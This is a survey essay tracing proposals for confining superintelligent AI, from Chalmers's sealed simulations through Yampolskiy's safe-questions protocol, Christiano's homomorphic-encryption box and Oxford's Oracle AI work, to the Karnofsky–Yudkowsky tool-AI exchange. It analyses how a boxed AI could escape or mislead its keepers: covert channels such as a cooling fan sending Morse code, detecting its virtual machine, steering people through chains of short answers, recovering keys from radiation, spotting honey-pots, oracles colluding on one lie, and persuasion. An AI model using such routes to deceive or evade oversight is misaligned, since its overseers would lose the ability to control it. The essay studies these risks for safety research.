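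Chalmers preferred slowing the simulation's clock to stopping it for moral reasons. If the systems are conscious, he wrote, switching off the simulation would be "a form of genocide". This worry follows from his view that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. He knew of no principled difference between neurons and silicon that would let one be conscious and not the other. Philosophers who think consciousness is essentially biological, such as John Searle, would not share the worry. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard a later version of the talk in New York and asked on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), why people could not simply unplug the machines. That would work only if somebody saw the danger in time and still wanted to unplug them, and Chalmers's argument about persuasion gives reasons to doubt both.

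If conscious systems matter morally, holding them captive also needs a defence. Chalmers, in his section on virtual worlds, discussed killing the inhabitants but not imprisoning them. Slowing a conscious system almost to a standstill is kinder than deleting it only if somebody eventually speeds it up again. Martin Budden, commenting under Wood's post, called the caging of intelligence repugnant and the proposed terminations worse. He also thought that an AI raised in a sealed world would see people as jailers, whereas one that grew up interacting with them might come to see them as "rather dimwitted parents" and feel some affection for them. Wood answered that people would feel this unease about any way of improving AI, and took it as a reason to be more reflective about the work.

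Chalmers proposed opening the barriers in stages for systems that turned out well. Their keepers would first allow limited communication, and later connect them to physical bodies and give them access to their own code. He suggested that the time to decide whether to open the barriers might come when the systems began to design others as intelligent as themselves.

Each stage removes a protection that Chalmers's own argument treats as essential, so the plan depends heavily on what the keepers learn while they can only watch the AI. Watching can expose bad values more easily than it can confirm good ones. A simulated world may never present the choices that matter most outside, such as how to treat a weaker species that controls resources the AI could use. The rule against letting information in helps, because an AI that does not suspect it is being watched has no reason to behave differently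 for its observers.

### The journal symposium and the 2012 reply

Chalmers's article became the subject of a symposium in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, wrote that he and Chalmers had agreed on the idea at a party after a consciousness conference in Tucson in 2010. Enough commentaries arrived to fill two issues. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, counted 26. Only three focused on how to achieve a good outcome, and three more on the character and consequences of a singularity. Most of these six did not engage with his article in much depth, which he thought appropriate because it had said least about their topics.

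According to Awret's summary, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen held that the brain is inseparable from its immediate environment and that confining an AI to a simulation would greatly diminish its abilities. Chalmers replied that engineers could simulate the AI's physical and cultural surroundings along with its brain, though this might take more computing power. His reply answers a doubt about whether AI is possible, but it creates a problem for confinement. If human-like intelligence needs human culture, the engineers have to put a great deal of information about humans into the simulation. They could avoid this only if the inhabitants developed their own culture, and an AI raised in that culture might be very hard for people to understand.

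Critics outside the journal doubted that anyone could hide that the world was simulated. A commenter called gwern pointed out under Wood's post that programs had often managed to detect whether they were running on a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. He added that a world able to grow an AI would need constant data and intervention from the people running it, given how much work system administrators already put into far simpler systems. Detection alone would weaken Chalmers's plan, even if the AI could not escape, because the plan depends on the inhabitants not knowing that their world is simulated.

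In another commentary, the philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that if Chalmers was right, people were probably living in a simulation, and their creators were likely to destroy them before they became a threat. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved. Superintelligent beings might leave millions running overnight and collect statistics at the end. They might be able to make such simulations fairly harmless, he argued, because the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that somebody watches. This softens the dilemma that a sealed world is either impossible or pointless. Collecting statistics still lets information out, but an inhabitant would find it much harder to manipulate someone who sees only an average over millions of worlds. The keepers would also learn less about any one system.

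The economist Robin Hanson was one of two contributors who preferred to control AI without sealing it off. He compared conflict between humans and machines to conflict between generations, which societies manage through law and contracts. He had already called the focus on differences between robot and human values a distraction, in a comment on the 2010 article quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Chalmers Reply #2*. Chalmers doubted that humans would have enough to offer AI+ systems in return, or that such systems would have much incentive to respect human law unless their values were close enough to human ones.

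The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers that would prevent anyone from building further AI+ until people understood the risks. Chalmers thought building such a nanny would be much harder than building an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time a nanny reached level *n*, somebody would probably have an ordinary system at level *n* + 1. The same reasoning applies to his own proposal, since a sealed world also takes extra work to build.

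The commentary closest to Chalmers's own subject came from Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who applied Lampson's vocabulary to AI. Chalmers praised its analysis of confinement and had little to add, but he was not sure he agreed that keepers should never release the AI, even when they had reason to believe it was benign. He argued that somebody would probably produce an unconfined AI+ sooner or later, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. This argument supports release only if the keepers have good reasons to trust the AI. If they are wrong, they will have released a dangerous system themselves, possibly years before a competitor would have.

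## Limiting what a confined AI can say, 2010–2012

Chalmers had concluded that a box that lets nothing out is pointless, so its keepers have to decide how much to let out and in what form. In his contribution to the symposium, *Leakproofing the singularity*, Roman Yampolskiy (2012) proposed that keepers ask an AI only questions with a few possible short answers, none of which should be able to do much harm. In 2010, Paul Christiano, later a prominent alignment researcher, had suggested using encryption to block every other way the machine might send a signal.

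### The AI confinement problem

Yampolskiy defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of keeping an AI system in an environment where it cannot exchange information with the outside world, through legitimate or covert channels, unless whoever runs the confinement authorises it. A system that gets around this restriction is said to have escaped.

Yampolskiy took the channels from Lampson, who saw a borrowed program as dangerous only because it could leak private data. In Yampolskiy's version, the program itself is the danger, and it may look for channels that its designers never thought of. His definition also covers incoming information, which Chalmers had wanted to keep to a minimum.

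In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy gave the example of an AI that controls the fan cooling its processor and uses it to send hidden signals in Morse code. Limiting the AI to one-word answers does little good if someone nearby is listening to the fan and knows the code. Yampolskiy's remedy was to run the AI inside a virtual machine, as security researchers do when they study computer viruses, to keep it away from the real hardware and the network.

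These measures deal with unauthorised channels. They do nothing to stop the AI from persuading people over a permitted channel, so its keepers also have to decide what to permit.

### Safe questions

Yampolskiy set out a scale of communication levels between an AI and its keepers, from unrestricted communication to none. He described a similar range of oracles in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), from systems able to answer any question to experts in one subject that reply only "yes", "no" or "unknown". He thought that open-ended questions invite manipulation, so for his own protocol he chose an intermediate level, which he called "safe questions". These are questions a human could answer without the superintelligence's help.

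His example is a scientist with two candidate cures for cancer, who thinks each equally likely to be the one that works. Developing and testing either would take about three years. If the scientist chooses by tossing a coin, finding the cure takes three years if the guess is right and six if it is wrong, or four and a half on average. An AI that knows the answer can cut this to three years by telling the scientist which to try first.

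Yampolskiy considered this question safe because both answers are equally probable, people could find the answer without the AI, and a one-bit answer leaves hardly any room for a hidden message. He compared having the AI's help to being a very lucky guesser on a multiple-choice test. If the AI lies, the scientist waits six years, the same as after an unlucky coin toss. A scientist who thinks the AI will name the right cure with probability p can expect to wait 6 − 3p years, which is shorter than the expected wait with a coin toss whenever p is above one half. After three years, the scientist will know whether the advice was good.

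Under the protocol, a group of experts would review each question before anyone put it to the AI. Simple programs with no intelligence would handle supervision, maintenance and communication, and would have no means of releasing the AI. Yampolskiy believed the protocol was verifiably secure against leaks even if the AI had read a full description of it. Security engineers generally want this property because a system that relies on a secret design stops being secure once the design gets out.

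### How much a short answer can carry

If keepers permit k different answers to a question, each answer carries at most log₂ k bits.

| Permitted answer | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Yes, no or unknown | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| One of ten named options | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 1,048,576 | 20 bits |
| A message of 100 letters and spaces | 27¹⁰⁰ | about 475 bits |

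These figures count only the answers themselves. If the AI can also choose the second within an hour at which it replies, its timing carries another log₂ 3,600, or nearly 12, bits. It can also refuse to answer a yes-or-no question, which gives it a third possible reply. Keepers can remove both extra signals by passing on the answer at a fixed time and treating silence as a "no".

The number of bits also limits how much harm the AI can do by choosing its answers badly. Suppose that tossing a coin instead of asking the AI would lead to disaster with probability q. Since q is the average of the risks of the two answers, neither answer can carry a risk above 2q, so a hostile AI can at most double the danger. With b bits it can multiply the danger by at most 2ᵇ, which is about a million for twenty yes-or-no questions. If twenty random answers would lead to disaster one time in a billion, a hostile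 AI choosing them could raise the risk to about one in a thousand. If the original risk were one in a million, the AI might be able to make disaster certain.

This is a good argument for short answers, and it explains why the protocol needs its other conditions. A one-bit limit restricts how many answers the AI can give but doesn't restrict how much harm an answer can do. A single "yes" could release the AI or start a war. If q is one half, the limit of 2q is 1 and guarantees nothing, so the protocol protects the keepers only when they would have been willing to let a coin decide.

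### Problems with the protocol

One early reader of the proposal could not see how anyone could construct such a question for a non-trivial case. In the cancer example, the scientist thinks the two cures are equally likely to work, but they may differ in ways the scientist has not considered. Research on one of them might, for example, reveal an easy way to make a dangerous virus. The AI could know this and recommend that cure for that reason. The damage from a single question is limited, because the coin would have picked the same cure half the time.

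The risk grows when the keepers ask many questions. Suppose they ask the AI to make twenty research decisions, each with two options that are harmless on their own, and one of the roughly one million possible combinations leads to catastrophe. Keepers who tossed coins would almost never hit on that combination, but an AI that knew it could steer them there in twenty answers. Experts who reviewed each question separately would find nothing wrong. If each question also depended on the earlier answers, reviewing every possible question beforehand would mean looking at 1,048,575 questions.

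Keeping each answer short doesn't limit the total information the AI can convey either. Keepers who wanted a 100-character message could extract it by asking 475 yes-or-no questions about its contents. The review would have to catch this, which it could do by requiring that people be able to find each answer themselves. But that requirement would also make the AI less useful, because it could tell people which of their own ideas to try first but couldn't give them new ones.

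Picking from a list could still be very useful. With 1,024 candidate cures instead of two, a team testing them one at a time in random order would need more than 1,500 years on average to find the right one, while an AI could identify it in ten bits. People could find that answer unaided only in principle, however, and by choosing among 1,024 options the AI could multiply the risk of a bad outcome by up to 1,024. A longer list gives the keepers more help but also gives the AI more freedom to steer them.

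The same reader asked how the protocol would stop a determined superintelligence from making people want to relax the limits bit by bit. The AI might not need to try. If one-bit answers save the keepers years of work, they will wonder what ten bits would do, and caution will be harder to maintain, especially since a competitor may already be asking for more. If the AI correctly answered twenty yes-or-no questions whose two answers seemed equally likely, the keepers could be almost sure that it wasn't guessing, since a guesser would manage this about once in a million attempts. That would show that it knows the answers, but it would be little evidence that the AI will be honest when a lie would serve it better.

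The reader also doubted the programs meant to sit between the AI and its keepers, arguing that even an unintelligent program can be gamed. This objection is weaker for a program that passes on the AI's answers if those can only be "yes" or "no". Such a program has so few possible inputs that engineers can test them all, which they can't do for software that displays text or pictures. The objection is stronger for the programs that maintain the AI, because they do more complicated things.

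### Christiano's cryptographic box

Limiting an AI's answers does not stop a leak that nobody has noticed. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano (2010) pointed out that even an AI with no output that people read must run on a computer, which emits heat and electromagnetic radiation. It is hard to know what a superintelligence could do with these. Christiano proposed encrypting the AI itself, so that anything that leaked from the machine would be meaningless.

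In public-key encryption, anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only someone with the secret key can unscramble it. A homomorphic scheme also lets people calculate with the scrambled data. For example, a toy version of the RSA cipher encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Somebody who has only the 8 and the 31 can multiply them and again keep the remainder, which is 17. Encrypting 8, the product of 2 and 4, also gives 17, so this person has multiplied the two hidden numbers without learning them or their product.

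With numbers this small, anyone could work backwards to the originals. RSA also allows only multiplication. A scheme that allows both addition and multiplication can carry out any computation, and cryptographers call it fully homomorphic. Nobody knew whether such a scheme was possible until shortly before Christiano wrote, when Craig Gentry showed that it was, assuming a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is too hard for computers to solve.

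With fully homomorphic encryption, keepers can run an encrypted program without ever decrypting it. The computer processes numbers that look random, and even a perfect record of its heat and radio emissions would reveal only how long the program is. Christiano argued for this by contradiction. If the AI could affect the world in a way that a computer could detect, an observer could use that effect to tell the encrypted AI from some encrypted harmless program, which the encryption makes infeasible. Unlike Lampson's masking, which worked only for channels that the designers had found, Christiano's argument also covers channels that nobody has thought of, provided that the cipher holds and the secret key stays well away from the machine.

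Christiano wanted to use the box to get a "friendly" AI, Yudkowsky's term for one that reliably benefits people, from an unfriendly one he called Hal. The keepers give Hal whatever information about the world it wants, which Chalmers would not have allowed, and let it run for a set time. Hal can write a modified version of itself to an encrypted output. The keepers then destroy Hal and automatically test, without decrypting the output, whether it is a program they can certify as friendly. They decrypt only the test's one-bit result. If the program passes, they run it encrypted and decrypt only its output to them. If it fails, they do nothing more.

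Christiano called the known homomorphic encryption schemes very inefficient and expected them to improve over years and decades. If encryption slowed a computation by a factor of a million, one hour of the AI's thinking would take about 114 years, and the AI would lose the speed advantage that Vinge gave his prisoner. Christiano later wrote that homomorphic encryption was "an unnecessarily huge hammer" for the job. He thought much faster methods were possible in theory, and that nobody had looked for them because cryptographers didn't care about unfriendly AI and the people who did care thought the approach was hopeless.

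The secret key is another weak point. Somebody has to use it to decrypt the result, and a computer doing so typically gives off some radiation, from which a sufficiently powerful AI with detailed enough sensor data might recover the key. Christiano suggested doing those calculations on a quantum computer, which could probably guarantee that nothing leaked, or "shredding" the key so that no complete copy exists. The second method, he said, would need a new cryptographic tool to decrypt the final message. Encryption also can't protect the keepers from one another, because anyone who holds the key can read everything out of curiosity or greed.

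### What happens when the keepers decrypt the answer

Once the keepers decrypt something, the encryption no longer protects them from it, so the safety of the scheme depends on the filter that decides what they see. Christiano thought the filter could be very strict for some problems. Suppose the keepers ask for the two prime factors of a 600-digit number, smaller one first. The answer is hundreds of digits long, but there is only one, and a computer can check it by multiplying. The AI can only give the answer or withhold it, which amounts to one bit of influence, so it can't hide a message in the digits. If a problem has 1,023 acceptable solutions, the AI can give any one of them or none, which amounts to ten bits. Christiano acknowledged that an AI asked for one of several solutions can influence people by its choice.

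His filter is in one way better than Yampolskiy's, which allows only questions that people could answer themselves. People may be unable to find the factors of a large number, but his filter only requires that they can check the result. Few of the things people want from a superintelligence can be checked automatically, though. Mathematical proofs can be, but a computer can't verify that a medicine will be harmless in thirty years.

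The first commenter on Christiano's post raised the problem of checking friendliness, which may be the hardest thing to check. The commenter, who was thinking about such proofs, expected them to help well-meaning programmers preserve an AI's purpose as it rewrote itself. Certifying a finished AI from a hostile superintelligence would take much stronger proofs. The commenter thought it very unlikely that people would ever be able to do this and build a hostile superintelligence, yet still be unable to build a friendly AI directly. Christiano replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the hostile AI could do the hard part. He conceded that stating in a formal language what friendliness means might be as hard as the original problem. He also thought people were very unlikely to build a friendly AI before a hostile one, and remarked that if both of them were right,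 "then we are in trouble".

The commenter had the stronger argument about certifying friendliness. A filter can test only for properties that somebody has defined, and nobody had a usable definition of friendliness. Christiano partly accepted this in a note he added to the post after many readers had raised the point. He agreed that certifying friendliness was probably incredibly difficult, but wrote that the core of his article was a general technique for quarantining dangerous code, and that keepers could use it for narrower questions before they could certify a friendly AI.

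Another commenter argued that a sealed AI might still influence its keepers by creating people in its own mind, whom the keepers might feel obliged to help. Christiano answered that the quarantine was not the weak point, and that running an encrypted AI was no worse than simply having its code. That answer seems too quick, because code that nobody runs contains no suffering people, while a running encrypted program might, and the keepers could not check without decrypting it. A conscientious keeper might therefore be tempted to open the box, even though the AI had sent nothing out.

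Christiano returned to the subject on 20 December 2010 in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, where he imagined a genie far cleverer than all human scientists and engineers combined, which hates its owner and wants to destroy civilisation. It sits in a bottle and can speak only through a filter that can change its messages in any way the owner chooses. Filters and encryption stop such a genie from saying the wrong thing but give it no reason to answer well, so it can refuse to answer, or answer only when that suits its plans. Yampolskiy's protocol also limits the damage from bad answers without giving the AI a motive to supply good ones.

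People have continued to publish follow-ups to the cryptographic box on the same forum. Going by their titles, these include a December 2023 plan to build a box with perfect secrecy, an August 2024 case against the whole approach and a July 2026 claimed solution.

### Yampolskiy's own verdict

Yampolskiy thought that long-term, secure confinement of a superintelligence was unlikely to be possible, but he hoped that his protocol would give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

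In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, Roman Yampolskiy explained why he still thought confinement worth working on. Many people were sceptical, he wrote, but nobody had proved mathematically that holding a superintelligent mind was impossible. He compared the box to a prison. Some people have escaped from even maximum-security prisons, yet prisons make society safer overall. He also thought mainstream scientists would accept the work more readily than most other proposals, because related fields such as network security, encryption and the detection of hidden messages were already well funded. He thought that building a machine with a lasting desire to be kind to people was very likely to succeed if done correctly, but nobody knew how to do it.

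The prison comparison is only partly reassuring. Prisons work because the guards are about as clever as the prisoners and police can usually catch someone who gets out. Society can also tolerate a few escapes a year. If a single escaped superintelligence could do irreversible harm, a box that usually holds would be worth much less. The comparison fits early systems better, as long as people can still recapture or switch off one that escapes. Yampolskiy also expected confinement to help most in the early stages.

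The time gained by boxing an AI also depends on how many developers do it. Yampolskiy's rules slow down only the developers who follow them, and *The AGI Containment Problem* judged such measures, including his and Christiano's, too burdensome for projects with competitors. Yampolskiy still supported confinement as a temporary measure. In the survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), he and Sotala, a researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put confinement and oracles among the most promising proposals for the medium term. For the long term, they preferred having machines learn human values or building them with human-like minds.

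Yampolskiy (2022) went beyond his earlier doubt about boxes and argued that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. If he is right, the protocol could still delay a disaster, but the permanent solution that the delay was meant to give time to find might not exist.

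## Question-answering oracles, 2012

Yampolskiy and Christiano took the AI's motives as given and tried to limit what it could say. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute considered a wider range of measures, including shaping what the AI wants. They defined an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and studied this narrow case because the general problem of controlling a superintelligence had proved harder than expected. The LessWrong wiki page *Oracle AI* credits Bostrom with the name, though Good was already calling such machines oracles in 1962.

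Stuart Armstrong also wrote a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), in which he assessed each of the main methods of control.

### What the design assumes

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom made three assumptions about the machine. It runs on hardware in one limited place, such as a computer, so its keepers can confine it. They can switch it off and restart it without destroying the hardware, which lets them start afresh after each question. Its background knowledge sits in a separate read-only module that they can connect or disconnect, so the oracle doesn't have to relearn subjects like chemistry after each restart. Today's language models fit the last assumption badly, because training stores a model's knowledge and skills in the same parameters.

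Armstrong argued that a safe oracle is strictly easier to build than a safe AI that acts on its own. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each have to give an autonomous AI most of their own values before they considered it safe, but they would all want the same oracle, one that stays in its box and answers accurately. He wrote that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi does not matter for a safe oracle. He supported the argument with a rough appeal to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A full description of a group's values would be very long, so Armstrong estimated that general safe AI was many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle, though he told readers not to take the calculation too literally.

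The argument works best for factual questions. Groups with different values would disagree about the best answer to "How should we reduce poverty?", and an oracle has to use somebody's values to answer it. They would probably also disagree about who gets to ask the questions.

### Why accuracy is hard to specify

Even for factual questions, engineers would have to define an accurate answer precisely enough to build a machine that aims for one. Truth alone is too weak a standard, because "the economy will change" is a true answer to almost any question about the economy. The oracle also has to be informative, so it has to pick out the facts that matter to the questioner. That requires a good model of what people care about, and building one is much of what made the general problem hard.

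An oracle's answer can also cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose a government asks whether a bank will fail this month and publishes the reply. If the oracle says no, the bank has a 10% chance of failing, so the answer has a 90% chance of being right. If it says yes, customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 95% chance of failing. An oracle built to maximise its chance of being right will say yes, and will probably destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. This requires no ill will, and a check of the oracle's past predictions would show an excellent record. Armstrong later worked on formal oracle designs meant to remove this incentive.

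Like a machine built to prove theorems, an oracle rewarded for accuracy would benefit from more computers. It could also benefit by influencing its operators to ask easier questions.

### Physical security and limits on information

Armstrong would first deny the oracle manipulators and, as far as possible, control over anything with moving parts, so that it cannot build a manufacturing capability. The keepers could put it in a Faraday cage filled with inert gas, surround the cage with explosives that a gatekeeper is willing to set off, and bury everything in a concrete bunker. He preferred crude barriers to clever ones because, he wrote, an oracle might hack an advanced electronic lock with a blinking light but couldn't kick down a wall without limbs. He thought that engineers already understood physical security well and that keepers should always use it, but that it would not be enough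 to make an oracle safe. At best, it leaves social engineering, the manipulation of people, as the oracle's only way out.

Limiting the oracle's output makes that slower. Armstrong considered an oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", close to the restricted oracles Yampolskiy described. Keepers could instead let it give a probability to three figures. One such answer can carry as much information as six of the restricted replies, but Armstrong noted that the keepers might then need fewer follow-up questions, offsetting some of the risk. Neither format stops the oracle from steering human development through the content of its answers.

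The philosopher Toby Ord suggested resetting the oracle after every answer. The keepers wipe everything it has worked out and restart it, with its background knowledge intact in the read-only module. The oracle then can't remember its earlier answers, which makes it harder to carry out a plan that depends on a long series of them. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom rated resetting above the other limits on what the oracle knows. Lampson's first rule for a confined program, in 1973, similarly required it to keep no memory between calls.

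Resetting is less effective against an oracle that cares about events after its own run. Every restarted copy is the same program, so each can predict much of what the others would say. If the keepers quote an earlier answer in a later question, the new copy can read whatever its predecessor put in that answer. The keepers also have to explain the background of a long project again after each reset.

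Armstrong also suggested running the oracle on a virtual machine inside another virtual machine, which he called adding fake levels of reality. An oracle that broke out of one level could not be sure it had reached the real world, and might hold back in case somebody was watching from the next level. He thought this useful for a highly technical oracle that answers highly technical questions, whereas Chalmers had recommended virtual worlds for early AI in general. Technical questions suit the method because an oracle can learn much less about the people asking from a problem in pure mathematics than from a question about next year's elections.

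Armstrong expected least from restricting what the oracle learns. He thought it could deduce huge amounts from any question, much as Yudkowsky's fictional humans did from their grids of digits. He again appealed to complexity, since no computer can calculate exactly how much a piece of data reveals to an ideal reasoner. A superintelligence would also estimate this better than people can, so its keepers could give a great deal away without ever finding out.

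### Testing the oracle's answers

Another group of methods is meant to detect when an oracle has started to misbehave, so that its keepers can shut it down. In Armstrong's version of test questions, people ask the oracle only questions they could answer themselves, given enough time. After it has answered, they thoroughly check a random sample of the answers, perhaps a thousand. They have to choose the sample afterwards because an oracle that could recognise a test question might answer it differently. Armstrong thought this would give a pretty good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness however many questions people asked.

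The estimate is reliable for the average answer. If the oracle lied in 1% of its answers, the chance that a thousand random checks would miss every lie is about one in 23,000. But if it gave a million honest answers and told one lie when it mattered most, a thousand checks would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Like Yampolskiy's protocol, the method also rules out questions that people could not answer themselves.

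Honey-pots are temptations, such as extra computing resources or the answer the oracle has been looking for, placed where it is forbidden to go so that its keepers can see whether it breaks its instructions. Armstrong considered them important for detecting betrayal during early development but nearly useless against a superintelligence. He compared them to the apple in the Garden of Eden, which works as a test only if Adam and Eve are not clever enough to recognise it as one. An oracle that ignores the bait may therefore be cautious rather than honest.

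Keepers could also give the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would succeed only if all of them told the same one, which Armstrong thought unlikely if the oracles were quite different and did not know one another's motives. He noted that this is a rare case in which restricting the oracles' information helps, because it keeps them from learning about one another.

Comparing several oracles' answers to detect lies works less well when their output is limited. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so any two oracles that lie will agree. With 1,024 possible answers there are 1,023 false ones, and two oracles that picked among them at random would almost never match. But if several oracles would benefit from the same outcome, such as their own release, the same false answer may serve them all, and they can choose it without communicating. Armstrong judged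 this whole group of checks probably too uncertain to rely on.

### Shaping what the oracle wants

Armstrong expected the most progress from motivational control, because capability control already seemed well understood. Complete success would amount to building a friendly AI, but he thought even partial success could add to the protection the other methods gave. He described the task as ethics in reverse, because the keepers know roughly how they want the oracle to behave and have to find motives that would produce that behaviour.

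One approach is to write explicit rules. The rule "stay in the box" requires definitions of the oracle and of staying in. The definition of the oracle presumably has to include exact copies, slightly modified copies and any set of programs that would behave the same way. The definition of staying in has to let waste heat leave the box, for example, but not a laser that blasts through the wall. The definitions also have to keep working if the oracle's beliefs change. If it adopted a theory of physics without electrons, rules written in terms of electrons would no longer restrict it.

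Time causes similar trouble. Armstrong imagined an oracle that considers it acceptable to painlessly kill someone who would die within a microsecond anyway, if this brings some other benefit. If the oracle could redefine its units so that a millennium counted as a second, a microsecond would last almost nine hours, and the exception would cover anyone with less than that to live. He thought the other rules would be easier to write once the oracle understood space and time correctly, and that a few good ideas might be enough to give it that understanding.

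Reinforcement learning avoids the need for many of these definitions. People reward the behaviour they like, and the system can pick up concepts that nobody could have spelled out. If it understands them properly, it will follow the spirit of its restrictions and not just the letter. But its keepers may be unable to tell whether it has understood them, even if they can read its code. Its concepts may also shift when it moves from training to real use. Because people supply the rewards, training also gives the oracle practice in social engineering, by teaching it to model people closely and give replies that please them.

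Armstrong's other option was a utility function, a formula that assigns a value to each possible outcome. This is easier to check than the tangled result of reinforcement learning but much harder to write. He thought a complete utility function for a friendly oracle was hardly easier to design than one for a friendly AI, and that anyone who could design it could probably build a friendly AI and would not need an oracle. Some partial measures looked more practical, such as a steep discount rate, which makes distant results count for little. If the value of a result halved with every hour of delay, a result a day away would be worth less than a ten-millionth of its value now, and a long escape plan would hardly be worth starting.

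Another partial measure, which Armstrong had proposed in 2010, is utility indifference. It adjusts the oracle's utility function so that the oracle is indifferent to the consequences of one chance event, such as a random signal that sets off the explosives around the box. If the expected utility is the same whether or not the signal comes, the oracle gains nothing by blocking it. Armstrong suggested that designers could also make an oracle indifferent to how its answers affect people. It would then have no motive to manipulate anyone, provided that the designers had defined the answers and their effects correctly, so the problem of writing definitions remains.

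### Why the box is not enough

Confinement limits an oracle's influence to its answers, but people intend to act on those answers, so an oracle could be dangerous without leaving the box. Its design for a new technology might contain what Armstrong called a "poison pill", a harmful feature that nobody can detect. An oracle could also become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to turn it off, whatever it did.

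The people who run the oracle are another weak point. Armstrong cited Yudkowsky's box games and argued that a real oracle should be far more persuasive than a human player, like a committee of extremely clever people cooperating perfectly at high speed. It could make the kind of promises Chalmers had described and exploit rivalries between its keepers and weaknesses in their institutions. Even an honest oracle would be dangerous if its owners used it for selfish or destructive purposes. Armstrong concluded that nobody could consider a superintelligent AI safe merely because it was in a box.

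He still defended the work against the objection that the effort should go into stopping the development of general AI altogether, because he thought it unlikely that anyone could persuade the world to stop. He called his survey of the methods "a generally discouraging exercise", but blamed this on how little anyone had studied them and expected much progress for relatively little effort.

It is less clear how much safer an oracle would be, and the two papers differ. In the shorter paper, which he wrote alone, Armstrong called oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs in the abstract and found "strong reasons" to think them safer in the conclusion. In the abstract of the longer paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI" but remains potentially dangerous, and in the conclusion they gave reasons to think oracles safer without calling them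 strong. This difference doesn't show that the three retreated from a bolder claim, because Armstrong alone made the stronger claim, and he cited the longer paper as already accepted when he made it.

The word "strictly" is defensible for a single machine, since a free AI can do everything the same AI can do in a box, and more. It is harder to defend when people's reactions are considered, because they may believe an oracle where they would doubt an independent agent, or switch one on years earlier thinking it is safe. According to LessWrong's wiki, people have long debated whether boxed AIs are safer than free ones.

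### Karnofsky's case for tools

Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the whole discussion of oracles had started from a mistaken picture of AI. In May 2012 he explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, complained that the Institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and replied that Karnofsky's complaints, including this one, were either correct or, if wrong, had not yet been clearly answered in writing.

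Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes for distance and likely traffic and displays the best one for the user to follow or ignore. An agent and a tool both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool reports it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives that scored well. Karnofsky argued that if programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the instructions to act.

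He distinguished a tool from an oracle. He thought Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had assumed that an oracle was an agent trapped in a box. A tool has no overall goal, so it has nothing to gain by escaping or deceiving its user. It may misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but this is an ordinary error that users can look for.

Karnofsky's strongest argument was that complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way. The Singularity Institute hoped to work out in advance which goals would be safe for a superintelligence, then build one with those goals. He put the chance of this plan ending in catastrophe above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory. With a tool, people could see what an AI proposed to do under a given goal before any machine acted on it, and could keep revising the goal in response.

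Some people thought that an AI able to rewrite itself would inevitably become an agent. Karnofsky replied that programmers could let a tool improve itself for a fixed number of rounds, or up to a set level of intelligence, and the result would be another tool. Others feared that a tool would need to act to collect data. In his design, a tool works from fixed data and can report what else it needs and why. People could let it collect some kinds of data without approval once experience had shown that this was safe. Still others said that competition would push developers towards agents anyway. He answered that developers in such a hurry would ignore the Institute's safety theory as well.

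### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that Karnofsky's description hid most of the difficulty. An AI cannot score every possible plan. Even for a Rubik's Cube, where a solution is easy to score by counting its moves, researchers took about thirty years to show that twenty moves always suffice and to write a program that finds such solutions. They had to study the structure of the problem and invent new methods. An AI that beat people at planning in general would have to do similar research and write its own programs, and its answers would depend on what it found easy to invent as well as on what the user wanted.

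Yudkowsky counted four parts of Karnofsky's tool that nobody knew how to build. The tool has to understand what the user wants, predict the effects of actions, find good plans and explain them. Even explaining is hard. If a user asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people could not check for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted.

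Designers could require plans that the user understands, but they would then need a standard for a good explanation. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction true and ends the disease at no cost. If designers scored the tool on good outcomes instead, it might tell the patient something false that led to a good result. Yudkowsky considered the instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else "just more English", which no one had yet turned into a safe program.

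Karnofsky answered in the comments with a more precise proposal based on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. A program would calculate AIXI's best plan and print it using a fixed method with no goal of its own. It would also use AIXI's predictions to answer questions about the plan's effects. People would adjust the goal until the plans looked safe, carry them out by other means, and automate more of the process as they gained confidence. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own sensory input, by combining a huge number of programs, and that nobody knows what the parts of each program represent. People could therefore ask it to maximise something it would sense but not something in the outside world. He called this problem unsolved.

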